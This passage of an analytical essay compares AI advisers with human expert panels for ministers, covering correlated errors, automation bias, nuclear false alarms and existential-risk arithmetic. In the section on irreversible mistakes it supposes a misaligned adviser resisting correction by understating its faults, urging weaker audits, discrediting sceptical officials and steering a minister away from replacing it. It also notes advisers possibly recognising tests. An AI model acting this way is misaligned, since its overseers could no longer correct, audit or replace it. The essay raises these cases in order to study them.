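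The second premise is harder to defend. A technical fault in a machine may need a kind of explanation that nobody would ask of a person. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Explained in terms of beliefs and aims, the software "thought" the nose was too high and tried to lower it. That is accurate, but engineers also needed to know that the software was relying on a single, faulty sensor. Investigators can also take software apart without violating the right to privacy that limits how far anyone may probe a person's mind.

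Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second on different grounds. He argues that we tolerate opaque human decisions because the hidden processes behind them are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and safe. AI systems vary in design, change quickly and might reach decisions that no human would consider. If so, an AI system could be as good as a person at giving plausible reasons and still be far more dangerous, and its reasons might even disguise the danger.

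This is a convincing reply to the second premise, because equal opacity does not imply equal risk. But Hill overestimates human reliability. Montes's hidden reasons were dangerous to her employer, and an unchanged model may be more consistent than an official at the end of a long shift. The instability he describes mostly comes from differences between models, or between versions of one model. He doesn't try to show that AI systems are as dangerous as some people fear, and he acknowledges room for doubt.

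So neither premise holds in general. Zerilli and his co-authors are still right that we shouldn't require a full account of a system's inner workings merely because it is a machine. The standard should depend on what could go wrong and how else people could find out. A ministry might accept a few sentences of explanation from a system that plans bus routes, but insist on adversarial tests and access to training records for one that advises on epidemics.

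### The institutions that catch mistakes

People rarely have to detect bad expert advice on their own. Journals send papers to reviewers, courts hear appeals, rival agencies dispute one another's conclusions, and journalists publish what officials would prefer to hide. Some of these checks are weaker than their reputation suggests. When Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*, the reviewers found fewer than three on average. An appeal helps only people who know a decision went against them and can afford to contest it. Dissent from rival agencies may change little, as it did before the Iraq war.

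The equivalent institutions for AI are much younger. Developers evaluate their models before release, outside auditors examine some of them, and users report incidents afterwards. Checks before release can miss obvious faults, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o's flattery. As a counterpart to rival agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models for harmful behaviour, though Anthropic reported that its tests used simulated situations and did not try to estimate how likely such behaviour was in practice. The two companies also cooperated voluntarily, whereas rival agencies tend to have a legal duty to do their work.

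Outsiders can test a public chatbot more thoroughly than almost any human institution. The Open Data Institute could never have put as many questions to a benefits office as it put to chatbots. But if a ministry gives a model its own instructions and confidential files, outsiders can't see what that version recommends. Journalists investigating a human panel may find a member willing to talk, but with an AI adviser they would need a source at the developer or in the ministry, and that person may not know about the fault.

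Incident reports have a similar weakness, because someone must first realise that AI was involved. A patient who receives the wrong treatment may never learn that a chatbot drafted the doctor's notes. Existing checks on human experts can also cover AI advice, since the people who review an expert panel's forecast can review a model's too. These reviewers will catch fewer mistakes if they defer to the model or look only for the kinds of mistake that people make. Hospitals could only start counting surgical instruments once they knew that surgeons sometimes left them inside patients, and nobody yet has a list of AI advisers' common mistakes that could be used to design similar checks.

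All these institutions work best when somebody eventually learns the right answer, but for many decisions nobody does. Kleinberg and colleagues call one version of this the *selective labels problem*. Like the loan officer, an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so a mistaken rejection looks the same as a correct one. The minister has the same difficulty when she closes schools. In other cases people learn the answer too late, as happened to the parents who put babies to sleep on their fronts.

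Rare disasters are especially hard to learn from. Suppose the ministry wants to be 95% confident that its adviser gives disastrous advice in fewer than one outbreak in 1,000. It would need to see about 3,000 outbreaks without any disastrous advice, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. At three outbreaks a decade, a human panel would take 10,000 years to build that record. An AI adviser could work through 3,000 simulated outbreaks in a few days. A perfect score would be good evidence about outbreaks like those the simulation's designers imagined, as long as the adviser did not behave differently because it recognised the test.

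## Does AI advice replace human judgement or get added to it?

The minister can compare her panel with an AI adviser only if the two work separately, but many people who advise ministers already use AI systems in their work.

### AI in government offices

Britain's annual survey of civil servants first asked about AI in autumn 2025 (Dunton, *People Survey 2025*, 2026). The official results, in *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026), cover 343,961 people in 102 organisations. In the median organisation, 27% said that AI saved them an hour or more a week. The share was 57% at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and 22% at the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions. HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* gives 54% for the business and trade department, 50% for the Treasury, 49% for the energy department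 and 48% for the Foreign Office. AI seems to save more time in departments that mainly develop policy than in those that mainly collect taxes or pay benefits.

These figures don't show how many officials use AI to prepare advice. They leave out anyone who uses it without saving an hour, and they don't separate time saved on briefings from time saved on meeting minutes. In a trial described in Government Technology's *AI could save civil servants two weeks each year*, 20,000 civil servants used tools such as Microsoft Copilot to draft documents, summarise meetings and prepare reports, saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Such help can change advice even when an official writes the recommendation. If a summary of twenty studies on school closures omits the two that found no benefit, an official who relies on it may recommend closure more strongly than the evidence supports.

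Tech.eu reports that Britain's technology secretary and AI minister had not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. The government still expects officials to use AI, and a spokesperson said AI tools supported the work the two ministers direct.

Ireland restricts AI-written official documents, but The Irish Times found that the rules differ by department. The finance department tells staff not to generate government memos, ministerial speeches or answers to parliamentary questions with AI, though they may use it as an aid. The transport department lets AI produce first drafts of some official documents. The health department allows generative AI for official work only with an approved business case.

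Most of these rules control who writes the final text and do little to keep the analysis independent. At the Department of Public Expenditure, for example, staff may use AI for initial background research but not to generate material for memos. If two officials ask the same model which studies matter, they could both repeat its mistakes even if they write every word themselves.

Governments use AI at several stages of lawmaking. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an Italian Senate system that groups similar amendments and a New Zealand test of AI-drafted explanatory notes for bills. The US government plans to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for regulations. In Britain, the Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, and experts then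 spent 22 hours checking its work. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all.

In Estonia, AI acted as an outside check on human work. A member of the public built an AI tool that found a mistake in legislation. The mistake let online casinos avoid tax and cost the state about €2 million a month.

### When the second opinion is partly a copy

Once a panel's members consult an AI model, the panel is no longer an independent baseline for judging that model. If the two score equally well, the panel may just have repeated the model's answers. Spiro found no clear sign of this copying among forecasters, but looked only at the first few months after ChatGPT's release. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that even without copying, people and models can make the same errors because they rely on the same literature and data.

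This matters most when the minister uses one adviser to check another. Suppose that a plan contains a serious error, and that the panel and the AI adviser each have a 5% chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). More generally, if each adviser misses a share *p* of serious errors and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both miss one is

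*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance of a double miss if the advisers are independent. The second comes from the definition of correlation. If we score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, each adviser's score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of the two scores is the chance of a double miss minus *p*², and *r* is that covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives the formula.

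| Correlation between misses | Chance that the second adviser misses what the first missed | Chance that both miss a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second adviser catches nearly half of what the first one misses. An independent adviser would catch twice as much, and less than a tenth as many errors would get past both. Copying can easily produce a correlation this high. If the panel repeats the AI adviser's verdict in half of all cases and judges the rest independently, the correlation is exactly 0.5.

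An experiment with doctors makes it possible to measure this effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts also show how often the doctors were wrong, both when the system was right and when it was wrong.

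| Decisions | Doctors wrong before seeing the AI answer | Doctors wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 736 | 29% | 17% |
| The 644 on which the AI system was right | 27% | 10% |
| The 92 on which the AI system was wrong | 48% | 66% |

These counts give a correlation between the doctors' errors and the system's of about 0.15 before the doctors saw its answer and 0.49 afterwards. The doctors' answers became more accurate but much less useful as a check on the system. This is one study of exam-style questions with an older model, and a panel that discusses its conclusions might copy less. Still, it shows that using AI can improve advice while making it less independent.

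### Do people improve on the AI's answer?

The main benchmark for combined judgement is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person saw the system's output and made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. An update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the two.

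Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two working alone is somewhat biased against the combination. Researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, so its score tends to include some good luck. A ministry may have to choose before it knows which adviser is more accurate.

The result depends heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system did, the combination fell short of it by an average of 0.54. The table shows two examples from the review, along with the dermatology study. That study's counts imply that the AI system alone was right 87.5% of the time.

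| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Dermatology questions | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. For example, people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling a system that can tell them apart.

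Adding human judgement to an AI system's prediction can make it less accurate, even if the people never see the system's answer. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, compared AI models with 346 managers and three trained investors at predicting which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.74 for the best model and 0.45 for the best investor. Merging those two rankings gave a correlation of 0.67. The researchers call this an "augmentation trap", but they only combined finished predictions and did not test whether discussion would have helped.

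Merging failed because it gave the weaker forecaster too much weight. Suppose the AI adviser's estimate of hospital beds is typically wrong by 100 and the panel's by 200, and their errors are independent. A simple average of the two is typically wrong by 112, which is worse than the AI adviser alone. If the minister gives the AI adviser four times as much weight as the panel, the typical error falls to 89, so even a much weaker panel can help. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the panel is zero.

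The Kickstarter study also shows that forecasters who are less accurate on average can be better at picking the biggest successes. The managers' combined ranking, with a correlation of 0.19, was less accurate overall than the best investor's. However, the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the investor's top five. The managers mostly confused mediocre projects with one another, while the investor missed some of the big winners. Similarly, a panel with a worse average record could still be worth keeping if it were better at recognising the rare outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

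### Too much trust and too little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Both can occur in the same group of people.

People find it hard to recognise a bad AI adviser unless they learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed difficult reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, misleading chatbots persuaded them 21% of the time and accurate ones 67%. Without this feedback, misleading chatbots persuaded them 48% of the time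 and accurate ones 38%.

The researchers chose questions that people often got wrong and told the chatbots which side to argue, so the rates may be lower with ordinary advice. But the importance of feedback is worrying, because the minister often never learns whether her advisers were right.

People may not be naturally wary of machines. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants relied on chatbots more than on human advisers (83% compared with 65%). The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes an older study in which people preferred human advice on imaginary medical and financial decisions. The two studies used very different tasks, so they don't prove that attitudes have changed.

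Sources can make bad advice more persuasive. In the dermatology study, when the AI system was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no source supporting the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought they saw one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a careful official who checks the sources could still be misled.

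The doctors made more mistakes by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. They kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where the system could have corrected them, and abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where it was mistaken. Experience may not solve this problem, because more experienced pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) relied less on AI advice. This may protect them from its mistakes but also lead them to ignore it when it is accurate. Time pressure seemed to increase reliance, and the minister has only a week.

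*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point on telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. When the AI advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for young members of the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex. Training might explain the gap, but so might timing, because the public took the test three years earlier.

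The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure probably exaggerates the problem because it counts people who did not switch answers. For cadets, it covers 516 trials, almost as many as all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so many of them may have agreed with the advice from the start.

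Distrusting a machine can still be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and shot the aircraft down.

### When a combination helps

A person and an AI system can do better together than either would alone only if each is right in some cases where the other is wrong, and someone knows which cases those are. The dermatology study met the first condition. In 219 of the 736 decisions, exactly one of the two was right at first, the system in 171 and the doctor in 48. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right in 94% of all decisions.

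The doctors, who did not know this, ended up with the right answer in 141 of those 219 cases (64%). Always siding with the system would have been right in 78%, so a person with the final say would have to beat 78% to improve on the AI system. If the AI adviser is right in most disagreements, a reviewer who is right slightly more than half the time will make its advice worse.

Giving the reviewer explanations and confidence ratings to help them choose made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Deciding in advance who does what is more promising, but only three of the experiments did this, and their average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could easily be chance. The minister could ask the AI adviser to project the number of cases and ask the panel to judge things that aren't in the files, such as how many nurses would have to stay at home with their children if the schools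 closed.

She could also have the panel write down its conclusions before it sees the AI adviser's. This keeps the panel's first judgement independent and lets her staff measure how often the panel and the AI miss the same errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so asking the panel first need not lose this benefit. The doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone, though.

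### Which arrangements add risk?

If the minister replaces her panel with an AI adviser, she mainly exchanges one set of errors for another. If the AI is clearly more accurate, she will probably make fewer mistakes than if she let a weaker panel overrule it. But she no longer has a panel to disagree with it, and replacement can add risk across many countries if their ministries all use the same few suppliers.

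Adding an AI adviser to an independent panel is the best arrangement for catching errors. If the panel misses 5% of serious errors and the AI adviser misses 2%, both will miss only 0.1%. But the minister must deal with more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 10% of sound plans, at least one will object to 19% of them, and some of the resulting delays will do harm. It can also add risk if a persuasive AI adviser talks her out of the panel's correct advice.

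When a panel uses AI internally, the AI replaces some human judgement and also adds risk. Suppose this panel adopts the AI adviser's verdict in half of its cases. It now misses 3.5% of serious errors instead of 5%, so its advice improves. The added risk comes from the minister's belief that she still has an independent panel.

People who consult an expert panel may find it hard to learn how much it relies on AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a university timetable with a human adviser. When the adviser made a mistake, participants trusted the adviser less, even if an AI assistant corrected it and the final timetable was right. They did not trust the assistant any more for catching it. Experts therefore have some reason to let AI correct their work where the people they advise can't see it.

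If the minister then consults the same AI system as a second opinion, 1.05% of serious errors will get past both, because in half the cases the first opinion also came from that system. That is fifteen times the 0.07% she might expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

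## Does the comparison change when the stakes are existential?

If a ministry handles an outbreak badly, thousands of people may die, but the survivors can dismiss their advisers and do better next time. Nobody could do that after an existential catastrophe, so a small difference in the chance of one could matter more than a large difference in everyday accuracy.

### A break-even rule

Let *H* be the existential risk over a decade if decision-makers rely on human advice alone. Suppose that better advice from AI systems would remove a share *f* of this risk, but that the AI advisers would bring a risk of their own, *A*. This includes the danger that misaligned advisers steer people towards disaster, as well as honest mistakes that human advisers would not have made. The total risk with AI advice is then approximately

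(1 − *f*)*H* + *A*

which is lower than *H* only if *A* is less than *fH*. (The formula counts twice the rare cases in which both kinds of catastrophe would have happened, but this makes almost no difference when the risks are small.)

Nobody knows the real values. If *H* were 2% and *f* were 0.3, better advice would reduce the existing risk to 1.4%, so *A* would have to be below 0.6%.

The minister needs to use the mean of the possible values of *A*, not just her best guess. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *A* is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The advisers are then probably very safe, but the mean is about 1% (0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10%), which brings the total risk to 2.4%. Almost all of the added risk comes from the 10% chance that the advisers are dangerous. To pass the test, she would need to be at least 94% confident that *A* is 0.01%.

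An imperfect audit could give her that confidence. If it exposed half of the dangerous advisers and never rejected safe ones, only 5.3% of the advisers that passed would be dangerous, and the mean of *A* would fall to 0.54%. If it exposed only 22% of them, the mean would be 0.81%, which is still too high. These detection rates are close to the highest and lowest averages in AuditBench, so an audit of about today's quality might or might not be enough, even if dangerous advisers did not recognise the test.

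The limit on *A* also rises with *H*. Someone who thinks human advice leaves a 10% risk per decade could accept AI advisers with an *A* of up to 3%, while someone who puts *H* at 0.2% should reject anything above 0.06%. This seems to give pessimists about human institutions more reason to welcome AI advice, but many of them expect most of the danger to come from misaligned AI, so they may well think *A* is high too.

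### False nuclear alarms

We have little direct evidence about *f*, partly because AI systems have almost no track record in long-range forecasting. For *H*, we can at least look at how people have behaved when a mistake might have started a nuclear war.

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. Bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an airborne command post took off (Kimball 2019). Three more malfunctions followed within months. In one, at 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that computers showed 2,200 missiles. (The National Security Archive dates this call to the previous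 November.) Three days later, the computers produced nearly the same false warning. It went less far up the chain of command, but some bomber crews still started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

The best-known Soviet case happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground-based radar showed nothing unusual.

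The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) praises Petrov's judgement but doubts the common claim that he saved the world. At least three levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision to act, and the project considers it certain that someone would have recognised the mistake. Podvig (2025) describes the launch procedure in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership would first have had to issue a "preliminary command", probably after a conference call between the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leadership ordered a launch.

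This is good evidence that one officer's mistake would not have been enough to launch the missiles, but not that the alarm was harmless. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that the alarm could have led to a preliminary command, and this might have frightened the Americans during an already tense autumn. Podvig acknowledges that hardly any documents about Soviet incidents are available, so historians depend mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

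Petrov's case doesn't clearly favour either human or AI advice. The designers of the satellite system were proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals, and it took a person with other knowledge to see that the computers were wrong. But the levels of command above him relied on a strategy that left time to wait, and they would have worked in much the same way if the adviser in the bunker had been an AI system. According to Podvig, a Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has included the option of responding to reliable data about a missile launch, although Podvig doubts that this is necessarily the preferred option. If leaders act on warnings alone, a false warning becomes more dangerous, whether it comes from a person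 or an AI system.

We can't observe how close each known alarm came to causing a war. If ten alarms each had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was 9.6%. If each had a 0.01% chance, it was only 0.1%. A nuclear war also might not have been an existential catastrophe, so the alarms leave *H* very uncertain.

### Does survival show that people are safe?

Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about eight decades without being destroyed, but this record may overstate how well human institutions can manage them. If a war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that, for this reason, people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would destroy all observers.

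For example, suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has only a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. In each period, there is a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives. Survivors looking back will therefore typically find an eruption in only one period out of eleven. If they take this as the true rate, they will underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

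Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation leaves out the evidence from survival itself. If eruptions were that common, life would have had about a one in 156,000 chance of lasting twenty periods, compared with 18% if they happened in one period out of eleven. Survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence cancels out the bias, so survivors with a long enough history can trust the rate they observe.

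The objection often relies on an analogy with fishing. Someone whose net has six-inch holes will catch only large fish, so she learns nothing from her catch about how many small ones are in the pond. But the size of the holes usually has nothing to do with the number of small fish, whereas the existence of people today depends on how dangerous the past was. Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched life on Earth from safety. The Martian would take life's long survival as evidence of low risk, and a human who knows the same facts should draw the same conclusion. Thomas admits that philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but the comparison with the Martian is persuasive.

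Even if Thomas is right, eight decades is a short record, and the record for engineered pandemics and advanced AI is shorter still. A risk of 5% per decade would have given humanity a 66% chance of surviving eight decades, and a risk of 1% would have given it a 92% chance. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.4. At the usual 95% confidence level, it doesn't rule out even a risk of 30% per decade. With an *f* of 0.3, AI advisers whose expected risk was 1% would pass the break-even test if *H* were 5% and fail it if *H* were 1%, and we can't tell from humanity's survival so far which is closer to the truth. Thomas's example also assumes that people know how often an eruption is fatal, whereas nobody knows the equivalent for false alarms.

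### Is "no worse than people" good enough?

The break-even rule covers only one period, but a low risk in one decade does little good if a catastrophe soon follows. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines the value of reducing existential risk when later risks remain. He challenges the claim that reducing it has astronomical value, far more than reducing poverty, for example.

Suppose that every century of human existence is equally valuable and that existential risk is 20% in each. If humanity survives this century, it can expect four more, so survival is worth five centuries, including this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of survival and is therefore worth a tenth of a century (0.02 × 5). That is valuable, but the value becomes very large only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.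 The table gives Thorstad's results for the same reduction, measured in centuries of human existence.

| Risk per century after the perilous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | Period lasts 10 centuries | Period lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

AI advisers that only match today's institutions might not be good enough. If human institutions leave an existential risk of 20% per century, equally dangerous advisers would leave it unchanged. Advisers that permanently removed 30% of the risk would reduce it to 14% per century. That would roughly double humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries, from 11% to 22%, but humanity would still probably not survive that long. To end the time of perils, the advisers would have to remove nearly all the existing risk and add hardly any of their own. If they prevented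 every other catastrophe but brought a risk of 1% per century themselves, humanity could expect to survive about 99 more centuries, or about 999 if the risk they brought were 0.1%.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall that far, but sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will cause the drop. One commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper objected that this possibility is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another replied that the idea of an aligned, godlike AI that fixes everything forever is "severely unproven". Both have a point. Thorstad's model shows what AI would have to achieve, but gives little evidence about whether it can.

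Even if relying on AI advisers would make humanity much safer in the long run, it may be much better to wait before starting. Suppose that the advisers would raise this century's risk of catastrophe from 20% to 30% but reduce it to 0.1% in every later century. They would fail the break-even test for this century, yet increase humanity's expected future from 4 centuries to 700. That gain could lead people to start too soon. If the advisers have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when people first rely on them, starting now gives humanity a 90% chance of reaching safety. If another decade of research would reduce that chance to 1%, and the decade itself carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, waiting gives humanity a 97% chance (0.98 × 0.99).

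### Advisers that warn and coordinate

The case for a large *f* is that AI advisers could do more than correct individual mistakes. Goldhaber imagines a world in which everyone has a trustworthy adviser that explains what they could lose in an intelligence explosion, and each person knows that everyone else is getting equally well-reasoned advice. People who had kept their worries to themselves discover that most others share them, and a large majority comes to support a halt.

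In Goldhaber's other scenario, governments are competing to build powerful AI and each has a reason to sabotage the others' systems. AI advisers help the governments understand one another's positions and suggest hardware and institutions that could verify an agreement. He insists nobody should build the advisers to argue for a particular policy, since people would then stop trusting them.

Better information would prevent some dangerous races but not all. Suppose two governments can each either race or hold back. Each values the outcome at 10 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. If racing alone is worth 8, a government does better to hold back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. An adviser that credibly raised this estimate from 40% to 60% could stop the race. If racing alone is worth 12, however, each government does better to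 race whatever it expects the other to do, and an honest adviser would say so. The governments would then need penalties or inspections that changed the payoffs. Advisers might help design these, but governments would still have to accept them.

Thorstad's doubts about wisdom apply here too. A nation with 5% of the world's population would protect at most twenty times as many people if it acted for all of humanity, which he argues is far too small a change to end the time of perils. Voters may also reject a government that is much more patient than they are. But Goldhaber's hope also rests on better information, not just on making people more generous or patient. Many people would be in danger themselves, so better information could change their minds even if their values stayed the same.

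Another difficulty with his proposal is that advisers that reason alike may also make the same mistakes. Suppose that ten governments must all hold back to prevent a catastrophe, and that each adviser has an 80% chance of recognising the danger. If the advisers err independently, all ten governments receive the warning only 11% of the time. If the advisers always agree, all ten receive it 80% of the time. Similar advisers are therefore much better for an agreement that everyone must join. But in the other 20% of cases nobody receives a warning, whereas ten independent advisers would almost never all miss the danger. Independent advisers are therefore safer if one persuasive warning would be enough to alert the other governments.

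### Mistakes that people can't reverse

Some people prefer human advisers because human mistakes are usually recoverable. Doctors eventually stopped telling parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and investigators exposed the intelligence errors about Iraq's weapons. A misaligned AI adviser might resist correction. It could understate its own faults, recommend a weaker audit, or persuade a minister that her most sceptical official was incompetent. If she asked whether to replace it with another system, it might give an answer designed to keep itself in place.

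When the stakes are existential, AI advisers could be more dangerous than human advisers even if they erred less often, because each mistake might be more likely to do permanent damage. Suppose that human advisers make ten major mistakes in a century, each with a 1% chance of doing permanent damage. The chance of at least one permanent disaster is 9.6%. If AI advisers made only two major mistakes in that time, but each had a 10% chance of doing permanent damage, the chance of at least one permanent disaster would be 19%.

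However, the human mistakes that people recovered from are not a fair sample, because existential risk concerns the errors that are hardest to correct. If a false alarm had led to a nuclear launch, nobody could have called back the missiles, and a single escape of a deadly enough engineered virus might be irreversible. Human institutions also resist correction, for example when industries capture their regulators or officials hide bad news. But the members of an institution do not all share one purpose, whereas copies of a misaligned model might all resist in the same way.

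Most AI mistakes involve no such resistance, because an adviser that simply misread a case report has no reason to defend its error. The concern applies only to advisers that are misaligned and capable enough to influence how people check them. Even these would be easier to remove if they could only advise and people still had other sources of information. The weight this asymmetry deserves therefore depends mainly on how likely misalignment is, which nobody can yet estimate well.

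### Growing dependence

Better advisers may also create a danger precisely because they are better. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb to a height from which a fall would kill her, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that safety measures could similarly delay an AI disaster until AI is more powerful and the disaster is worse. Applied to advisers, the argument would be:

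1. AI advisers will eventually fail badly.
2. The more people depend on them when they first do so, the greater the harm.
3. More reliable advisers take longer to fail, and people come to depend on them more in the meantime.
4. So making advisers more reliable makes things worse.

Eventual failure may not be certain. If the chance of a bad failure were 1% this year and halved every year, the total chance over all future years would be below 2%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, so it can't improve without limit. They also think safety is hard to keep up because it requires precise control, while almost any misuse of power can do damage. But even if the risk levelled off at 0.1% a year, the average wait for a failure from then on would be about a thousand years, and people would benefit from good advice throughout.

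Whether a later failure is worse on balance depends on how fast dependence grows. An adviser that fails every ten years and does 10 units of harm each time causes an average of 1 unit a year. A better one that fails every hundred years causes less harm overall as long as each failure does less than 100 units. Cappelen and colleagues look mainly at the size of the first failure, which makes more sense when people might not survive it. They acknowledge, however, that if there is a maximum amount of damage, their argument works only until people depend on AI advisers so much that a failure might be existential. After that, further improvements in reliability are simply good, so the argument applies best while dependence is still growing.

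Relying on an adviser with a good record can make its failures more damaging, whether the adviser is an AI or a human institution. Investors relied on top credit ratings because these had seemed safe for years, so the losses were larger when the ratings failed. AI advisers could make this problem worse because one system can serve almost every ministry, bank and hospital at once.

The analogy's weakest point is the assumption that greater reliability must lead to greater dependence. Chalk inevitably helps the climber go higher, but a minister can buy a better adviser without giving it more decisions. Cappelen and colleagues allow that handles fixed to the cliff might be a good idea, because they both make climbing safer and give the climber something to grab when she falls. A panel that can work without AI would protect the minister in a similar way. But it would have to keep practising on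 real cases, which gets harder to justify with each year that the AI adviser turns out to be right.
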